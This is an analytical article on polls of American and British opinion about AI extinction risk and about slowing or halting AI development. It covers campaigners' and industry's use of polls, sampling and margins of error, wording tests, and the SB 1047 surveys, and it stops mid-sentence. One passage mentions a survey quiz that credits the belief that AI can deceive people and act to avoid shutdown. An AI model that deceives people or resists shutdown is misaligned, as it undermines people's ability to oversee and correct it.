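# Public polling on AI extinction risk as evidence of political room for blunt warnings

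## The argument from polls to political room, and who makes it

Since 2023, polling firms have regularly asked people, mostly in the United States, whether artificial intelligence might cause human extinction and whether governments should slow its development. Some campaigners cite the answers as evidence that a politician could speak plainly about extinction without losing voters. Their opponents say the answers reflect shallow worry or the way pollsters worded the questions. Others share the campaigners' fear but still think extinction is the wrong topic to open with.

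A few earlier surveys had asked about AI extinction risk, but such questions became much more common after two public appeals in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the "pause letter". It asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. FLI stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

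Then on 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of two leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Both appeals were simple enough to turn into survey questions, and pollsters soon did.

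### The argument in four steps

Political room is the range of things a politician can say or do without losing support. A blunt warning is a public statement that says outright that AI could kill everyone, without softening it into talk of general safety. The case that polls reveal unused room for blunt warnings goes roughly like this:

1. Many people fear that AI could cause human extinction.
2. Many people want AI development slowed.
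3. Voters would therefore accept, or even reward, a politician who says so.
4. Politicians underestimate all of this, and so they keep quiet.

Pollsters can measure people's fear of AI and their wish for a slowdown by asking about them. How voters would treat an actual candidate is mostly an inference from those answers. A survey of the public cannot establish what politicians believe about voters.

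"Accept, or even reward" also covers two claims. The first, permission, is that voters would not punish a politician for giving a blunt warning or backing a slowdown. The second, pressure, is that voters would reward a politician who acts on the risk, or punish one who does not.

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, but forgets about it for months and votes on grocery prices, is still giving permission. Permission only requires the fear to be common enough that the warning doesn't sound mad, and support for a slowdown to be common enough that backing one doesn't provoke a revolt. Many voters could even disagree, as long as few of them cared enough to switch sides. Pressure also requires salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people worry about and vote on. A survey with questions only about AI can't establish salience, because respondents never have to weigh AI against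 other issues.

Whether politicians underestimate public concern matters to anyone who hopes that publishing polls will change what politicians do. If legislators already know the numbers and stay quiet because they think the concern is weak, another poll won't change their minds. An issue that wins votes should also attract ambitious candidates, so candidates' silence is some evidence that the concern creates little electoral pressure, unless they have misjudged the electorate.

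### Campaigners who cite the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023, comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It introduced itself that August with *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a release based on a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, 76% of whom thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The release says that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also says that politicians "are incentivized to support AI slowdown policies" because a strong majority of voters wants them, but concedes in the next sentence that AI was less salient than other political topics. That is a large concession, because politicians have little to gain from a majority that votes on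 other issues.

The press reported the figures with little of this context. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* described AIPI as a think tank that measures opinion and provides policy expertise, but did not mention its aim of shaping opinion.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has since shifted to using polling mainly to argue for binding standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, worded as lasting until research proved such systems safe. AIPI reads the second result more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition. A ban is a stronger measure than a slowdown, so these results do not contradict the 2023 poll.

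In Britain the campaign group ControlAI used stronger language. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for it online on 16 and 17 January 2025, and 73% favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) called the findings a "public mandate". TIME's headline, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, is close to the claim that politicians have fallen behind their voters. ControlAI pairs the polling with blunt speech, and its *2025 Impact report* describes meeting lawmakers to tell them "without mincing words" what is at stake. But "mandate" is a strong word for the result of a two-day survey, since parties usually earn one by campaigning on a policy and winning.

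The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a poll in October 2025 alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports the underlying survey of 2,000 US adults, in which 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark's 95% appears to be everyone else, which would include people who were unsure and people who want rules but no halt. A better measure of what he was describing is the 64% who said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, which is still a clear majority.

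Nate Soares makes almost no use of polls in arguing for blunt warnings about AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In MIRI's mid-2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says in passing that the key concerns are "widely supported", but he relies on anecdotes and endorsements of the book. At one dinner, the other guests would go no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material, and an elected official replied with a worry of their own, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Soares and his colleagues also approached seven national security professionals about the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

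Most elected officials declined to comment on the book. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but at the time of the essay none of them would do so in public. Soares takes this as a sign that a public conversation is ready to start. The same behaviour would fit politicians who have judged their voters correctly and see nothing to gain from speaking publicly.

He and a friend had already disagreed over a similar case, SB 1047, a California bill that by Soares's account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a milder version might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too mild to make sense. He argued that people who believed everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual paperwork, and that politicians saw the bill as ordinary meddling in a young industry. He admits that each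 of them found support for what they already believed. When the book endorsements came in, the friend was impressed but pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Polls have one advantage over this kind of evidence because their respondents are not limited to people who came to dinner.

### Industry and its allies

People who want AI to move faster also have polls. On 23 July 2026 the New York Post published one that it had obtained exclusively. In *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, Barrab (2026) reported that the polling firm HarrisX had interviewed 2,011 registered voters and found that 56% viewed AI favourably, 36% viewed it unfavourably, and 71% called it the start of a new industrial revolution. HarrisX did not name a client in its own notice of the poll.

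Other polls that year found the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey from around the start of March in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. Fox News found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. The answer options may partly explain the gap between NBC and HarrisX. NBC's figures leave 28% of voters with neither view and HarrisX's only 8%, which suggests that NBC made it easier to stay neutral. That can't explain the Fox result, because nearly everyone in that poll took a side and more of them were still unfavourable.

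A favourable view of AI doesn't refute the campaigners, because many people evidently like the technology and also want its makers to slow down. In the *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), which HarrisX also helped run that same month, 68% of voters said the United States should slow AI development until there are stronger safeguards.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows the industry using polls to push a specific policy. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, reported that 75% of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. Seven months later, the AI Policy Institute asked about state laws and found that only 16% would have barred states from regulating AI, while half would have let them act until Congress did. The results are compatible, since a voter can want a national policy and still want states to regulate AI until Congress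 passes one, but a senator who saw only one of the polls would be badly informed.

The other response is to attack the polls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours rapid innovation, did this in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It criticised a survey by Blue Rose Research, not one by AIPI, and called it a Democratic Party messaging document. ITIF objected that the survey made respondents choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies, and had them read about an economy "already rigged for the elite" before giving their views. It also complained that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

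The complaints about wording are serious, and anyone can check them by asking the question differently. ITIF's dismissal of the superintelligence item as "a science-fiction hypothetical" is weaker, because a politician who gives a blunt warning is talking about that hypothetical, so it matters how voters respond to it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a broader charge, calling efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. His accusation is about funders and doesn't establish whether the poll numbers are right.

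Polls are also used to warn politicians against siding with the AI industry. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* tested a passage in which Andreessen calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. It found that 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed, and concluded that politicians might endorse such a statement "at their peril". More than a third of voters took neither side, so the result is little evidence of that peril.

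### Accepting the risk, advising against the opening line

Some people who believe in extinction risk think campaigners are wrong to lead with it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the argument works on lawmakers in private and credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred British parliamentarians that way. But it calls extinction "the wrong frame for building the public pressure that shifts political will". In effect, the essay accepts that there is a good deal of political room to talk about extinction but denies that doing so will produce public pressure.

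The essay's evidence is partly about turnout. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is a bit unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but the essay adds that town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. Message testing supports the same conclusion. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a paper co-written with the Seismic Foundation, found that extinction was a weaker theme than jobs or children.

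People in this camp disagree about what to do next. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning issues that already worry people, such as children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes any popular movement. He thinks the demands that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, are often poor policy and could displace extinction from whatever law eventually passes. He considers the public's vague support for regulation one of the field's best assets and fears that a badly run movement would waste it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that organised constituencies will shape the result.

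The argument depends largely on whether public pressure over a familiar harm can lead to action on an unfamiliar one. The forum essay cites Molly Russell, whose death a British coroner attributed partly to online content, and the Online Safety Act that followed, which covers far more than the original harm. But the Act still deals with harm online. Going from anger about chatbots and children to limits on superintelligence is a bigger step, and the essay gives no example of anyone taking it.

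### How to read a poll

Most of the surveys above use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer questions online. Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) and AIPI's June 2026 poll both recruited this way. AP-NORC (2026) instead recruits its panel by probability sampling. It selects US households at random from a list that covers about 97% of them, so that each has a known chance of selection, and then follows up by mail, email, telephone and in person. This costs far more, but it reaches people who would never volunteer for a survey.

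Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If people without a degree make up 60% of voters but only 40% of respondents, each of their answers counts one and a half times. The AI Policy Institute weighted its 2026 survey by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster chooses. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, their views on AI may differ too, and weighting on those five traits would not remove the difference.

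The margin of error describes how far a poll result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,007 respondents, that widest margin is 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reports 4.2, presumably because uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, here about 540 people. Subgroups have wider margins, nearly 7 points for 200 respondents even before weighting. On an opt-in panel, the formula also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample, and it doesn't account for errors from question wording on any panel.

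The sponsor of a poll largely controls its wording, topics, question order and press release headline. In AIPI's launch release, the share of voters who believe that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe is 83% at the top and 86% further down. A sponsor with a cause can still commission a sound poll, and AIPI hired an established firm and published its full results. The best check on such a poll is to read the complete questionnaire and then look for a similar question from a pollster with no stake in the answer.

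## Opinion polls on extinction and on slowing AI down

In 2023 alone, pollsters put the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to humanity's existence at anywhere from 4% to 76%. The pollsters asked different questions: whether extinction is possible, whether it worries people, how likely it is, and how it compares with other ways humanity might end.

AIPI asked about possibility in its launch poll. The polling firm YouGov has asked about concern in the same words since April 2023, so its results are the best guide to change over time. YouGov published the first two rounds together and repeated the question in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov published those for March and June 2025. Rethink Priorities, a US research nonprofit, asked about likelihood in April 2023 and again in June with a different question.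 The table also includes two later polls, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All the samples are American.

| Asked about | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AIPI, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 76% yes |
| Concern | YouGov, early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat |
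| Concern | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | Same, after a question on likelihood | 46% |
| Concern | YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| Concern | YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024, from Nanji | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| Concern | YouGov, March 2025 | Not stated | Same | 37% |
| Concern | YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | Same | 43% |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat |
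| Likelihood | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | How likely is AI to end humanity? (no time limit) | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years, and within 50? | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | What is the percentage chance by 2100? | Mean 26%, median 15%, commonest answer about 1% |
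| Ranking | YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | Concern about each of nine threats | AI fifth |
| Ranking | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Which single cause of extinction is likeliest? | 4% AI |
| Ranking | YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 citizens | Which causes are likeliest? (up to three) | 16% AI |

### Why the figures run from 4% to 76%

One voter could consistently give answers at both ends of this range. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5% and thinks nuclear war is more likely to cause it. That person would agree that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and might well tell YouGov they were somewhat concerned. They would not call extinction moderately likely within ten years, and they would name nuclear war as the most likely cause. So the poll results can differ this much without the public being confused or any pollster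 being wrong.

The time limit affects the answers. The share of respondents who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled when Rethink Priorities extended the period from ten years to fifty. AIPI's word "eventually" sets no time limit, and something can threaten humanity's existence without killing everyone.

"Concerned" is ambiguous too. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are concerned may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. The other answers in YouGov's second poll suggest that naming a danger is enough to produce some concern. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons doing so, but only 43% had been concerned about the end of the human race when YouGov asked without naming a cause.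 YouGov attributed this gap to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the broader event that includes it.

Ranking questions, by contrast, understate concern about AI. If everyone thought AI was the second most likely cause of extinction, a poll that allowed one choice would record 0% for AI. YouGov's August 2025 question is fairer because it allowed three choices, and AI still came behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Two months earlier, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but many of them evidently thought several other causes were more likely.

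Few people rule out human extinction from AI. In April 2023, 10% told YouGov that AI could not possibly end humanity, and in June 13% told Rethink Priorities that the chance was exactly zero. These are the most useful answers for a politician who wonders whether a blunt warning would sound mad, and they are among the best evidence campaigners have that there is political room for one. However, some people who answer 1% may simply mean no.

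People also seem to overestimate how many others expect extinction soon. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the actual figure.

### An average that describes few people

In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of Americans, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 26%, but few respondents gave an estimate close to that.

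Ten invented answers show how this happens: 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 78%. The mean is 26%, the median (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers) is 15%, and the most common answer is 1%, all matching the real results. Six of the ten people are below the mean, and the three most worried account for 72% of the total. If the person who said 78% had said 38% instead, the mean would have dropped to 22% and the median would have stayed the same.

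The median, 15%, is a better summary here, and it is still a startling estimate of the chance that a technology kills everyone by 2100. But Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what those percentages imply. It also advised communicators to expect that many people in their audience will start out thinking extinction very unlikely.

### Whether concern has risen

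In the YouGov series, concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, while AI systems were improving quickly, and then recovered. Most of the recovery came between March and June 2025, when concern rose from 37% to 43%.

The 6-point rise from March to June may be only sampling error. YouGov gave a margin of about 4 points for the June poll but no sample size for March. If the March margin was also 4 points, the margin for the difference between the polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and the rise barely exceeds it. It would not if the March margin was above 4.5 points. The 6 points could also be a rounded figure for a rise of as little as 5.2, which is within the margin.

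Answers to a related question make it more likely that the shift is real. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. A steady rise across four samples is harder to attribute to chance than a change between two. Even so, concern about extinction had only returned to its November 2023 level.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles online essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This may be a rise from the nearest earlier figure, the 44% of April 2023, though "destroy humanity" could cover less than extinction.

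On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations around the world reported the estimate. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

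Several polls followed within weeks. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) apparently covered the same poll. The Express Tribune article reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac published its 73% figure on 30 September, with 38% very concerned.

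Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with earlier polls is not a sound way to measure how concern has changed. The figure is 30 points above the 43% that YouGov found in June 2025, but slightly below AIPI's 76% from July 2023. AIPI's wording is the closer match, since "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", but even that comparison is not sound. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm, 53%, had changed little since March.

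The best evidence of a rise is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the new poll, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Fear of AI united the parties in 2023, as campaigners have often claimed, but it is now more common among Democrats. AIPI's 76% in 2023 included 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A Republican politician still has many worried voters, but has less reason than a Democrat to think their number is growing.

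Concern also varies by age. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This gap is a disadvantage for campaigners because older Americans are more likely to vote.

### What Pew has measured

AIPI, YouGov and Rethink Priorities all used opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* used a large probability sample, surveying 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. It found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Such a sample would be a useful check on the opt-in polls, but Pew reported no question about extinction.

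Pew asked the 57% of its sample who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Their most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, rather than loss of control or extinction. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so those who gave other answers might still have agreed, if asked, that AI could kill everyone. Still, the responses suggest that many people recognise the fear of extinction when a pollster raises it, but fewer bring it up themselves.

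### Slowing and stopping

Support for slowing AI down has been high since the first polls. In July 2023, 72% of voters in AIPI's survey preferred slowing development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Shortly after the pause letter, YouGov found 69% in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and its second poll that April found between 57% and 61% in favour across three randomly assigned wordings. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against.

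Some later questions made caution very easy to choose. In May 2025, 77% of respondents wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted it built quickly even if that meant mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox question at least included the main argument against a slowdown. But hardly anyone opposes being careful, and a voter who picks "careful" may not want a law that slows AI development.

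Questions about whether AI is moving too fast have a similar weakness, since they measure what people think of the pace, not what people think should be done about it. The questions also vary too much between polls to show a trend. In May 2026, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll. In mid-September, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that half of voters did in another poll. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gave AP-NORC's figure for 24 to 28 September as 64% of 2,140 adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The differences probably come from the samples and the answer options, not from Americans growing calmer over a summer that ended with insiders warning of extinction.

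The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked adults directly about policy. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, so many must have supported both. The 64% who wanted superhuman AI held back included 30% of adults who said nobody should ever develop it; the rest would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable.

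Respondents read a good deal about the subject before answering, including a passage saying that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Their answers about those risks were oddly uniform, with 66% saying that potential human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI and 61% saying the same of a transformation of society and values. The two figures would probably have differed more if people had weighed each danger separately. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason to hold back, perhaps because they thought it implausible or because the question confused them.

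Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a quiz about AI's current abilities were more worried. Of the high scorers, 79% accepted extinction as a good reason, against 48% of the low scorers. This may not mean that informing people would persuade them, because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who simply assumed the worst about AI would have done well on those questions.

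Fewer people choose to stop AI development when slowing it down is also an option. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Similarly, in AIPI's June 2026 survey, a ban had more support than no regulation but far less than mandatory standards. In ControlAI's British poll, 73% supported halting the "rapid development" of superintelligence, but this doesn't separate support for stopping from support for slowing, since slowing down would also end rapid development.

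In total, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents want companies to go slower or stop, which is good evidence of political room to back a slowdown. It is much weaker evidence of room to back a halt, which was the first choice of three in ten even after a month of alarming news. Binding safety rules have the widest support. In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

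## Tests of wording and of messages

Large majorities for caution are of little use to a politician if they disappear when the question is worded differently. Pollsters can check for this with a split-sample test, in which they give random groups different wordings and compare the answers. YouGov ran one in its second poll of April 2023, about the six-month pause that the pause letter had requested.

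### Rewording the pause question

One group of respondents saw only a question about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". A third group read both this and critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. The table compares their answers with those from YouGov's first poll and from Rethink Priorities.

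| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, second poll | No context | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The signatories and their critics | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, first poll | The signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% |

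About 330 people answered each version in the split-sample test, so each figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points and the differences could be due to chance. The larger gap, between 69% and 61%, came from two polls with identical wording. YouGov ran the first shortly after the letter appeared, when the news may have raised support. In the second, people had just considered nine ways humanity might end, which may have made AI seem less urgent.

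Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain its lower figure. It also used a different panel and gave people a neutral option, which 20% chose.

The answer options can matter more than the context. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review by the research group AI Impacts, lists a poll by the firm Public First in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, 72% preferred slowing down to speeding up. Far more people favoured slowing down than speeding up in both polls, but they were a majority only in AIPI's.

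YouGov also checked whether questions asked earlier in its poll had inflated concern about extinction. In the first poll, it asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then about the pause, in a question that included the phrase "profound risks", and then about the end of the human race. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a new poll without the intelligence question and moved the pause question after the ones on extinction. It also began with extinction in general, added eight other possible causes, and skipped the concern question for anyone who said AI could not possibly end humanity. Concern was 46% in both polls.

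That makes it unlikely that the original lead-in produced the result. But YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects may have cancelled out. Removing the alarming lead-in could have lowered concern, while listing possible causes of human extinction could have raised it. Slightly fewer people were concerned about extinction before the poll named any cause, which is some sign of the second effect.

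None of this shows that people had a view before the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. If most people react to any mention of AI with the same vague caution, their answers will stay steady across wordings even if they have given the question little thought.

Similar poll questions about AI can get very different answers. In January 2023, 9% of respondents told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with more answer options, and 48% gave that answer. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

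A question that does not mention AI gives better evidence that the fear exists outside surveys, because people who name AI unprompted are not just agreeing with a pollster's suggestion. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys in which Americans listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. AI was included by 7% in December 2022 and 34% in 2026. The surveys used only 300 people from an online panel, and the Observatory puts little weight on the exact figure.

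### The SB 1047 polls

YouGov's pause test had no group that read only the critics' side. Polls on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, show how much difference that can make.

In August 2024 the polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Before answering, they read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and might fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive companies out of California. The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client.

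A month earlier, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. AIPI described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they failed to take precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. The survey also presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worries about small and open-source developers.

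AIPI then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill in September and 25% opposed it. The lead narrowed as voters learned more. When they read fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they read which politicians, scientists and organisations were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

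The polls also differed on who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt found that 51% preferred federal policy and 25% preferred state policy. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The condition about Congress probably explains much of the difference.

The joint poll is the most trustworthy of the three because each side could object to the other's wording. It suggests that AI regulation can keep majority support after voters hear both sides, though Rosenblatt's result shows that it may not if they hear only the opposing case. A politician who backs a slowdown would face similar attacks, and would need enough money and airtime to answer them. The polls are weaker evidence about blunt warnings, because the arguments for the bill concerned hackers and biological weapons, not extinction.

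### Why people reject the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities has tested the CAIS statement, a warning that does mention extinction. In its June 2023 poll, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

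The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. One person recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that humanity still existed 39 years later. People staying in control of AI was mentioned by 8.8%, as were its benefits, and only 2.9% brought up science fiction.

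Many of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the statement's wording may have prompted the main objection. Some of these people may still support action on AI. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people, and many of the younger group cited climate change.

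About 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, rejected the statement and gave disbelief in extinction as a reason. Others may have felt the same without writing it down, people's stated reasons are not always their real ones, and the sample was unweighted. Still, few people dismissed the idea as fantasy, which is fairly encouraging about whether the public would permit blunt warnings. The answers are less encouraging about public pressure on politicians to act, since a voter who thinks other problems matter more has little reason to reward a politician for working on this one.

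### Ranking messages against each other

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

The researchers used a method called MaxDiff to compare 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. In each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so a typical respondent saw every message three or four times. A message scored well if people often picked it as most compelling and seldom as least compelling. The researchers then averaged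 the scores by theme.

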